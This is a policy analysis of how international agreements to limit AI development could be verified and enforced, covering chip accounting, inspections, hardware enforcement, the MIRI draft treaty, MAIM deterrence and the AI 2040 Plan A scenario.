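Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the US research organisation RAND, reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They divide verification into four tasks: confirming that the work a developer declares took place, that it followed the rules, that the same chips did no other large-scale work, and that nobody has a large undeclared stock of chips. A verification system is roughly as strong as the weakest of these checks, because a determined cheater would try to get past that one.

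The scheme has six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical signs such as power use. The three that rely on people are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers are largely independent, so one can catch what another misses. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a breach, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would catch it.

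Baker and colleagues assume a state determined to hide its violations. They consider only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, so smaller projects may fall outside the scheme. They think states would need little preparation to set up the verification layers that rely on people, but could not depend on the technical layers until engineers had solved a long list of problems.

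In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey ways to locate AI chips, confirm that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirm that tests of a model are genuine. They assume the violator is one of the world's most capable states, with physical access to the chips and billions of dollars to spend on breaking the rules. They want verification to make violations far harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take over 100 times as long. They also assume that governments want an agreement badly enough to let inspectors in.

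The last column of the table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates, made in November 2024, of how long each method would take to develop.

| Method | What it can confirm | What a rival could learn | Limits it suits | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns chips and where they are | Sites and total capacity | Training size | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | That a large data centre exists | Only what is visible from above | Large training runs | Under 1 year |
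| Physical inspection | How many chips a site has, and that they stay there | The layout of the site | Training size | Under 1 year |
| Restricted links between chips | That groups of chips cannot train a large model together | How the chips are connected | Training size, with deployment allowed | Under 1 year |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Little else | Training size | 2–4 years |
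| Secure processor beside each chip | What the chip is doing | Models and code, if the device is insecure | Training, deployment and AI-run research | 2–5 years |
| Re-running samples of work | That declared work took place | Models, data and code, if the site leaks | Training and deployment | 1–5 years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether staff know of a breach | Whatever staff reveal | Training, deployment and research | Under 1 year |

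### Declarations and chip accounting

Accounting for AI chips starts with a registry in which owners declare their chips and where they keep them. New chips are easier to account for than existing ones. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, so inspectors could follow each one from the factory to a data centre.

Chips already in use are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest.

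Owners then declare what they used their chips for. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 900,000 chip-days over 90 days. If inspectors can confirm how 95% of those were used, 45,000 remain unexplained, too few for a prohibited training run that needs 200,000. But 20 such data centres would leave 900,000 chip-days unexplained, so inspectors need to confirm a larger share as the total stock of chips grows.

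An enemy could use a list of data centres to choose where to strike, though Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Records of what the chips did are more sensitive, because they contain the models and code that rivals most want to steal.

Cloud companies could help with this accounting, much as banks help financial regulators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses this comparison and its main limit, that a developer running its own chips has no such intermediary.

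### Detecting data centres from outside

Observers can photograph a country's data centres by satellite without its permission. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level. They warn that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They also think observers can't fully rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state actively hides its data centres.

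Satellite images are useful for checking a high cap on the number of operations in a training run, but checking a low cap depends on tracking the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals whose strict caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for an H100, 10,000 chips would take almost eight years to reach the highest cap and about three days to reach the lowest.

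Caps may also have to fall over time as algorithms improve. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as caps fall, the search for hidden data centres will be the first part of verification to fail. If inspectors controlled the supply of new chips, however, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began.

Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, except perhaps when only those with more than 50,000 chips matter.

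### On-site inspection

Inspectors could start work within a year. They would count the chips in declared data centres, check the identity of a random sample, install cameras, and watch what goes in and out. The START nuclear treaty is a precedent for this continuous monitoring at the gates.

Counting chips does not reveal what they are computing, but inspectors can learn more without reading any code by restricting the connections between the chips. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange large amounts of data, while a much smaller group can answer users' questions on its own. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. A developer could then still offer a text chatbot but not efficiently train a large model. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need verification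 soon. The restriction might prevent some permitted uses, such as processing video, and new training methods could make it less effective.

Inspectors could also read the code. This would need no new technology and would suit almost any limit, but it would expose a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart make the general point that more access can make up for less mature technology. The methods that governments could use now are mostly imprecise or intrusive, and those that might give precise answers without exposing secrets need years of work. An agreement reached soon would therefore face the problem in prediction 4, that parties resist inspections that would expose secrets.

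Where developers put their data centres also affects how much inspectors would see. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, which would make inspections less threatening to the host country.

### Monitoring in and around chips

Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server can help to prove where the chip is. The server sends a message, and the chip replies with a signature made from a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Using several servers narrows the area. The method depends on keeping the key secret, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect it well enough against a powerful state.

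*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes location verification as non-invasive and suggests that export controls could be used to test tools that a later AI agreement would need. Reuters' *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) reported that the administration's AI plan recommended exploring location checks for advanced chips, but that the technology and its cost were still undecided.

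More advanced security features would let a chip sign a record of each job, identifying the model, code and data. A separate secure program could check these records and report only whether the developer had followed the rules. Some chips already have limited versions of these features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for use between rival states. Chip companies have strong reasons to put speed before security, and a government may not trust a chip that its rival designed. If existing chips proved unsuitable, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

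Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers could add them to existing chips and design them purely for security. Some would record samples of the data that chips exchange. Others would measure power use or temperature, and analysts would compare the readings with those expected from the declared work. These measurements are imprecise, and narrow margins of error might require a device for every chip, or millions in total. Using one device for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less exact.

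Each side would also want proof that the devices were not spying on it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties agree on a simple, published design, then scan the devices and take a random sample apart. Scher and Thiergart favour a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case. They estimate that a version for checking location would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. Some designs could also block prohibited work, and so enforce limits as well as verify them.

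*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The record would help inspectors check that the chips did the declared work and nothing else, but it would not help them find undeclared chips.

### Checking what a computation was

Inspectors can check a training run without repeating all of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data and settings. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and compare the results. Sampling is much better at detecting large violations than small ones. If each check reliably exposes a false record, checking 60 intervals has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval when 5% are false,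 but a 45% chance when 1% are false.

The inspectors need somewhere to carry out these checks without stealing the model. In one arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting side supplies and runs the computers, while the inspected side guards the room and controls what leaves it. Ideally, the only information that leaves is whether the developer passed.

Inspectors can use the same approach to check deployed models. They can regenerate a sample of a model's answers to check that the declared model produced them. They can also compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the model in use is the one that passed a safety test.

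Scher and Thiergart warn that evaluators do not always find everything a model can do, so even a secure test cannot rule out a dangerous ability. Similarly, Baker and colleagues say that inspectors might prove that a developer stayed below a compute limit without showing that the resulting model was safe.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

People who work on a prohibited project may report it, or reveal it when inspectors question them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a breach, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94%. For a team of 20, it would be 18%. Colleagues influence one another, so the real figures could be different, but large projects are harder to keep secret.

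Governments could encourage whistleblowers to come forward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Witnesses in another country might also need asylum for themselves and their families. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff.

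These methods can help check almost any limit, and narrowly worded questions would reduce the risk of exposing unrelated secrets. But their reliability is unclear because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. Intelligence agencies can search for violations without the other side's consent, but third parties may find it hard to check the agencies' findings.

Both long studies deal mainly with whether a method could catch a violation, and less with how soon. They therefore provide only indirect evidence on prediction 1, that conditional offers hold only if the parties see breaches quickly. A sensor that reports daily and an annual inspection might be equally likely to detect a breach eventually, but the inspection could come months too late.

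### Why AI research is harder to check

Limits on chips don't stop algorithms from improving, so some proposals would also restrict AI research. Scher lists 28 methods for checking compliance with such restrictions but is unsure how easy this would be.

Some AI research is hard to detect because it uses little computing power. Scher cites an analysis that found about half the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Satellite detection becomes reliable at more than a thousand times that scale, and Scher knows of no method that could find every group of eight chips in the world. The problem is somewhat smaller than the analysis suggests, because many ideas that work in small tests fail in larger ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier still need bigger experiments, which are easier to detect.

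Deciding what counts as prohibited research is also difficult. Inspectors can count chips, but they have to understand a change to training code to judge whether it improves AI capabilities, and even experts struggle to predict where an idea will lead. They would also need to see research plans and code, which are among the secrets developers guard most closely. Scher suggests that an AI system could read this material and report only possible violations. Both sides would have to trust that system and be sure it had seen everything relevant.

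Inspectors might do better by looking for the results of prohibited research. If they reviewed the code for every large training run, they could check whether it used new methods, wherever those methods came from. This would make the results of secret research harder to use on monitored chips, but it would not prevent the research.

Automating AI research makes verification harder still. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programmes to be useful. If AI systems do the research, a project may need only chips and a capable model. Inspectors would then have to examine what AI models were working on, not just confirm that no large training run was under way. They would also need to monitor almost every relevant group of chips, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.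 The one advantage is that close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than close surveillance of people.

### The dispute over an agreement with China

Chris McGuire, however, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that any agreement constraining China's AI development would be "impossible to verify" and that China would be unlikely to keep it. He led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia.

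McGuire argues mainly from China's intentions rather than from flaws in particular methods. China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States, and McGuire thinks it has a poor record on the commitments it has made. The United States sent technical experts to talks on AI safety in 2024, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. McGuire wants tighter export controls to extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks China would then be more likely to comply because it would fear that superior American AI could detect a breach. This suggests he thinks verification is possible under some conditions.

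Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* takes the opposite view. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it is also developing a pilot system that records network data and repeats computations on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification tools and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo thinks such tools could prove specific claims, for example that certain chips are only running models, not training them.

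These pilots can show whether the tools work on chips that their owner has opened to inspection, but not whether China would open its data centres or whether it has others that it has not disclosed. Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible for many agreements, even at short notice, but they assume strong political will and some cooperation from the countries under inspection. McGuire doubts that China has that will. Even if a treaty gave countries the right to inspect, they might not use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but Scher notes that none has ever done so.

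Imperfect verification can still be useful. In Gan's model of a pause, monitoring only has to deter a secret advance, at a cost no greater than what either country gains from cooperating. But real governments might demand near certainty, especially if they thought one missed violation could be decisive.

### Readiness and funding in 2026

The Institute for Progress concluded in August 2026 that none of the technical tools for verification was mature. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world were working on them. The cost of equipment is another obstacle, since a single rack of advanced AI servers can cost more than $3 million and an ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions.

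IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to lead a consortium with AI companies. The consortium would share test equipment, award grants and build a pilot data centre where outsiders could verify the work. It would also run a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected or for proving that another team has cheated. IFP proposes a further programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, modelled on the one that developed ways to monitor the 1963 nuclear test ban. If costly action makes an offer more informative, as prediction 5 holds, a company or government that paid for such work would give rivals more reason to believe its offer to slow down.

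These are proposals, and there may be little time to develop them. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. If serious work on secure processors for monitoring chips began now and took the two to five years that Scher and Thiergart estimate, the devices would be ready between late 2028 and late 2031. Governments that wanted an agreement sooner would have to rely heavily on intelligence agencies, large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. IFP warns that without better tools, "pacing" AI development could in practice mean pausing it.

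## How proposed AI agreements handle penalties, force and exit

Besides detecting breaches, an agreement has to settle how to respond to them, who decides, and when the limits end. Some proposals would have chips block prohibited work automatically. Others leave the response to a council of states, or rely on the fear that a rival will sabotage any bid for dominance.

### Chips that report and chips that enforce

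A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a secure processor much like the one Scher and Thiergart favour. It can both report and restrict what an AI chip computes. In *Part III* of their report on the technology, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe two kinds of agreement that states could build on it.

In a verification-based agreement, the devices only report on compliance, so a chip can still run a prohibited job. If it does, the other states will find the proof of compliance missing or wrong. They can then retaliate by other means or abandon the limits themselves.

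In a ruleset-based agreement, the devices enforce the limits. For example, a chip might refuse to train a model above a certain amount of compute unless the model passed specified safety checks. No state could leave immediately, because none could rewrite the rules on its own chips. A state with chip factories could start making chips without the devices, but the other states would have time to react while it built up a stock of them.

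Chips that enforce an agreement's rules could reduce the need for inspection. Governments could in theory let most chips go untracked, since the same rules would apply wherever a chip was, but Aarne and Petrie expect inspectors to keep looking for tampering. Chips also can't detect every danger, because harm often depends on how people use a result. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest a compromise in which chips block a few especially dangerous kinds of training, while developers of other powerful models share verified test results.

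### Who would control the rules

In the basic version of a ruleset agreement, a chip accepts new rules only if every member of a small group of approvers has digitally signed them. The approvers would be major states or blocs, and smaller states might share one seat. Any approver could veto a change, so the one least worried about AI would determine how strict the rules are.

The alternative is a vote. If new rules need seven votes out of ten, a state with four votes can block them alone, but the others can outvote a state with three. They might then pass a rule that slows down the type of chip or model that this state mainly uses. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason, as the Soviet Union did over the Baruch Plan.

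Rules would also need to expire, perhaps after three months, so that owners could not keep running an old version. But if the approvers failed to agree on new rules in time, every chip would lock. An approver could threaten to let this happen in order to win concessions.

Letting a majority of approvers extend the old rules would weaken that threat. But if one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly sign an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension took three signatures out of five, the state would need two accomplices.

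The greatest risk of a ruleset agreement is that a state secretly finds a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules, then vetoes any change, leaving its rivals bound by limits it no longer observes. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of such a failure could make this kind of agreement unacceptable to key states. In a verification-based agreement, the rivals could drop the limits as soon as they discovered the breach.

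This partly supports prediction 6, that parties accept automatic penalties less readily, though the reason differs from the one in the theory section. A state with a veto doesn't fear being outvoted, but it may still fear being unable to respond when someone else cheats.

Aarne and Petrie also compare the two designs with a simple model. Suppose that winning an AI race is worth 1.5 times as much to a state as keeping the present balance of power, that losing is worth nothing, and that defecting first gives the state a 75% chance of winning. Defecting is then worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, compared with 1 for staying in the agreement. A risk of about 11% that the race ends in a catastrophe, also worth nothing, cancels the gain. If the rival can respond quickly enough to cut the defector's chance of winning to 60%, defecting is worth only 0.9, even with no risk of catastrophe.

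In 2025 Aarne and Petrie concluded that verification-based agreements would probably be more stable, because a defector would gain less of a head start. They made an exception for a breach that could become decisive within hours, before anyone could respond, because only chips that blocked the work would be fast enough. They did not find this scenario particularly plausible.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

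*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on a council instead. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants to halt development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks.

The draft sets three limits, measured in computing operations:

| Type of training | Operations | Rule |
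|---|---|---|
| New models | Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | Above 10²³ | Banned |
| Any training below these bans | Above 10²² | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |

A group of 16 H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners would have to move any larger group into a declared facility within 120 days. The ban is strict even by past standards, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

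The Executive Council of the United States and China, which can add members, decides by consensus. A technical body runs the monitoring. In an emergency, its head can change the limits at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

A state that suspects a breach first asks the accused state to explain. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The Council can then order an inspection, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country can face up to 20 such inspections a year. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

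These procedures might work against most countries, but not against the United States or China, the two that matter most. The Council must approve each of these inspections by consensus, and the voting rules don't exclude a member accused of cheating. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each of the two run its own verification effort with access to everything the technical body learns, which would help them detect a breach but would not help the Council respond to it.

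Article XII lets any member take unilateral "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes, if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The attacker should try other measures first unless time is short, and it must publicly state its target and its conditions for stopping. The other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a ruling against its own attack.

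The drafters explicitly provide for force because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences, and because written rules might limit abuse. But a nuclear power whose data centres had just been bombed might not keep a promise not to retaliate. The provision also makes the trade-off between inspection and security behind prediction 4 harder, because chips are gathered in declared facilities partly to make them easier to disable.

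States that stay out would get no AI chips or equipment for making them, and they too could face sanctions or attack. Taiwan could accept inspections under a separate arrangement without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

The agreement has no end date. A member can withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but before leaving it must hand over or disable all its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms are meant to stop states from following the example of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested nuclear weapons.

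To leave legally, the United States or China would have to give up most of its AI industry. A government that wanted to leave would probably find it easier to break the agreement, and one that thought it might want to leave would have a reason not to sign. The drafters acknowledge that neither government was ready for such a deal in 2025. They suggest starting with a joint declaration and information exchanges, and introducing the full limits only at the fourth of six stages.

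### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that fear of sabotage could restrain states even without a treaty. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

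One argument for deterrence is that rivals have both the motive and the means to stop a state from building a superintelligence that it alone controls. Such a state could dominate the others, and if it lost control of the system, everyone could suffer. Large AI projects depend on data centres, power supplies and staff that are hard to protect. A rival could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. According to this argument, a state that expects such a response has little to gain from a bid for dominance, so it holds back.

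How well this works depends on how often the sabotage succeeds. Suppose a bid costs 20 and success is worth 100, so a bid is worthwhile only if its chance of escaping sabotage is above 20%. If rivals always notice the bid and their sabotage works 85% of the time, that chance is 15%, which is too low to justify bidding. If they notice only half of all bids, it rises to almost 58%, and deterrence fails.

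The difficulty of observing a rival's progress is therefore a serious objection to MAIM. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that MAIM's proponents underestimate this difficulty. A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether its owner is close to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues favour greater transparency between states, including inspections by AI systems that could confirm compliance without revealing secrets. States would have to cooperate to arrange this, and MAIM is meant to work without such cooperation.

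Critics at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also object that MAIM has no clear red lines, according to Longterm Wiki. A nuclear attack is an obvious event, while AI capabilities grow gradually. Two governments may disagree about when a project has become intolerable, and a state cannot avoid crossing a line it doesn't know about. Proponents answer that MAIM describes a situation that already exists, and that states can build verification and clearer rules on top of it. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat fully automated AI research as a particular danger sign. This narrows the question, but leading developers already automate part of their research, so states would still have to agree on how much is too much.

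The third main objection is escalation. MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on what it believes a rival is about to achieve, whereas mutual assured destruction has it retaliate after an attack. The rival may regard the sabotage as an act of war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the sequence of responses clear in advance, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These steps could make a crisis less deadly but might also make an attack more tempting.

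*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a separate approach to terrorists and other groups that states cannot reliably deter. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post from the strategy's supporters, argues that governments should keep large amounts of compute away from such groups, and that rivals have a common interest in doing so. The United States benefits when Russia keeps track of its fissile material, and should likewise benefit when rivals keep track of their chips. The post also concedes that a state with superintelligence would probably have to overcome nuclear deterrence before it could dominate everyone else, which it calls "a high bar". A nuclear power that trusted its deterrent would have less reason to risk a war over a rival's data centre.

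Some proponents want the US government to prepare for sabotage. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* recommends collecting more intelligence on foreign AI projects and developing offensive cyber capabilities to deter the most dangerous ones. These preparations would make the threat of sabotage more credible, but they would also give rivals a reason to hide their projects, which would make those projects even harder to monitor.

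### AI 2040: Plan A

In a third approach, the parties agree in advance on how they could destroy each other's computing power. It comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a US non-profit that studies the future of AI. Its researchers present the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

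Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and can check what the others are doing, according to a summary by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that interviewed the lead researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo. There is no global regulator. Companies publish their training methods, which makes cheating easier to notice and gives others access to safety research. Several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so that no single project gains an overwhelming lead.

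80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a deal in which, if it breaks down, the parties destroy the computing power they have added since it began. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's new chips, or the two sides could build new data centres in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its home territory.

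In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes this as a version of MAIM and uses the phrase "mutually assured compute destruction". Unlike the original MAIM, it limits the damage in advance, and both sides consent to it. It should therefore carry less risk of war, but the losses could still be enormous.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for lacking a procedure to settle disputes before anyone destroys anything. As AI became a larger part of the economy, more would be at stake in each disagreement, and governments might refuse to sign on those terms. A way to turn chips off temporarily would reduce this problem. Aarne and Petrie describe a system in which chips need a regularly renewed licence and each bloc can withhold licences from the others. They don't expect blocs to use this power often. Its main purpose is to give states that are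 behind some leverage over those that are ahead.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that during a long pause, more and more companies and countries would accumulate the chips and knowledge needed for very rapid progress. A defector could then use all the banned techniques at once and might have superintelligence within a week. Fearing this, each party would be tempted to defect first. If Forethought is right about the speed, a slow but fair dispute procedure would finish too late, and the case for chips that block prohibited work would be much stronger than Aarne and Petrie thought.

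Gan reaches a similar conclusion about stability with a model that assumes much slower progress. None of the single changes to the main example kept cooperation worthwhile for 32 months, but Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. Several changes together, such as cheaper monitoring, faster responses and joint safety research, might be enough.

Even perfect verification would not ensure that states keep complying. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a state is keeping its promises but cannot give it a reason to go on keeping them as the balance of power changes. Kill switches do give it a reason, since it would lose its new chips if it left the agreement, but that reason disappears if it learns to disable the switches.

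### Limits based on breakout time

The 2015 Iran deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments could respond in time if it cheated. This period is called the breakout time. An AI agreement could likewise set its limits so that a cheater would need a certain amount of time to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI.

One version of the proposal aims for a breakout time of two to three years, in the hope that even a bad estimate would leave at least one year. Negotiators could reach this target by allowing more capable models but fewer chips, or more chips but weaker models. If someone leaked a better training method, negotiators would tighten the limits to restore the breakout time.

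The main difference from uranium is that AI progress can speed itself up. A capable AI model can help researchers build the next one, whereas having half the enriched uranium for a bomb doesn't help a country make the other half. Better algorithms also shorten the breakout time. If a cheater is limited only by computing power, one year of progress at the slowest rate that Barnett cites cuts a breakout time of 36 months to 12. A single discovery can have a larger effect. The paper proposing the superintelligence agreement cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, which would reduce 36 months to five.

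The breakout time also depends on how close the rivals are. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader, and deterring it then requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

A fixed breakout time is therefore a better target than a fixed compute limit, but it is much harder to measure. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and physicists know how much a bomb requires, but no comparable measure exists for dangerous AI. The experiments on uncertain thresholds suggest that this uncertainty could undermine cooperation. Restoring a margin of two or three years might also mean deleting some of the most capable existing models, and inspectors cannot yet verify deletion.

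### When the limits end

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a limit by whether they reflect the real level of risk, are easy to check, leave states free to change their minds, and have worked in earlier treaties. Most conditions pass only some of these tests.

A fixed end date is easy to check and has plenty of precedent, but reaching it is no evidence that AI has become safe. Developers could also spend the final years preparing to race as soon as the limits expired. An absence of AI accidents is better evidence, though still weak, because systems that are safe under the limits might not be safe without them. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also deliberately cause an accident.

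Progress in safety research reflects the risk most directly but is hard to judge. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers to all ten questions on a list, and none succeeded. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had used the first test as its condition for relaxing a limit, the parties would have relaxed it too soon.

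Finke recommends postponing the decision on when to relax the limits, because nobody can yet write a good condition for it. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on these, they could extend the limits by two years or end the agreement. Any party could also leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A longer notice period might let a country outside the agreement catch up before the members could react. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

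By contrast, the draft superintelligence agreement keeps its limits in place until both Council members agree to relax them. Its drafters suggest waiting for, among other things, years of demonstrated success in AI safety research and a broad expert consensus.

The practical difference appears when the parties disagree:

| Proposal | How long the limits last | If the parties cannot agree | How a party leaves |
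|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence agreement | No end date | The limits stay | 12 months' notice, and it gives up its AI chips |
| Finke | Five years, perhaps seven | The limits lapse | Four months' notice |
| Rules enforced by chips | Renewed every few months | The chips lock, unless enough approvers extend the old rules | It builds chips without the devices |
| Plan A | Pause from 2035 to 2040 | No settled procedure | Both sides lose their new chips |

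A government that wants to resume development can do so under Finke's terms by waiting and refusing every proposal, while the draft agreement lets a government keep the limits in place by refusing to relax them. States that don't know which side they will be on in five years may find Finke's shorter deal easier to sign, as prediction 3 implies, though cheating would become more attractive towards its end.

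A limit can also depend on what a rival does. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published a few weeks after Plan A, suggests that the United States could start with domestic rules and adjust them later. One option would let AI companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. A more ambitious option would cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, in one example at about 1% a month. The United States would respond in kind if China adopted similar rules, and would loosen its own rules if China accelerated. This arrangement resembles the escalator clause in the London Naval Treaty, except that the United States would write the condition alone and could change it at any time. China would therefore have less reason to rely on it than on a treaty.

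### A suspected training run under each design

Suppose states A and B have agreed to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. B has declared a data centre with 10,000 chips and says it uses them only to run existing models. A's analysts notice that the site's power use looks like that of a large training run. If B is training a model there, the run could reach the limit in about three days.

If the chips enforce the rules, they stop the training run at the limit, and A does not have to accuse anyone. If they misclassify permitted work as training, they stop that too. At an assumed $3 an hour for each chip, the idle data centre would cost its owner $720,000 a day. It might stay idle until every approver, including A, had signed a correction, and A could delay signing. If B has found a way around the rules, the chips do not stop the run, and A may not learn of it until much later.

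If the chips only report, state A asks state B for proof of what the chips have been used for. An honest B can clear itself within hours, but must reveal something about its work to do so. If B refuses or the proof fails, A may resume its own development. If A was wrong to resume, for example because a device was faulty, the two states have restarted a race for no reason, though they can still agree to stop again.

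Under the draft agreement, B has five days to explain. If the Council then orders an inspection at once, B has another day to let the inspectors in. By the end of the sixth day, the run could have passed 2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the legal limit. This delay is harmless if the danger begins at 10²⁷ operations, which the same chips would take years to reach, but the inspectors arrive too late if it begins just above the limit. If both states sit on the Council, B can block the inspection, which leaves A to choose between accepting B's word and using force.

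Under MAIM, A decides for itself and can act as soon as it is convinced. A might corrupt the run through a cyberattack, which B could mistake for a technical fault. If A destroyed the data centre instead, replacing the chips alone would cost about $300 million, at $30,000 each, and B might retaliate. Plan A's kill switches would avoid a military attack but could destroy far more hardware. If each side had added a million chips since the deal began, a false alarm that ended the agreement could cost the two sides a combined $60 billion.

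| Design | Who acts | When | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips enforce | Nobody has to | At the limit | Idle chips until the approvers sign a correction |
| Chips report | A | Within hours or days | Some exposure of B's work, or a restarted race |
| Draft agreement | The Council, if B consents | About six days | An unnecessary inspection |
| MAIM | A alone | As soon as A is convinced | A ruined data centre and possible retaliation |
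| Plan A | Whoever holds the switch | At once | All the new chips on both sides |

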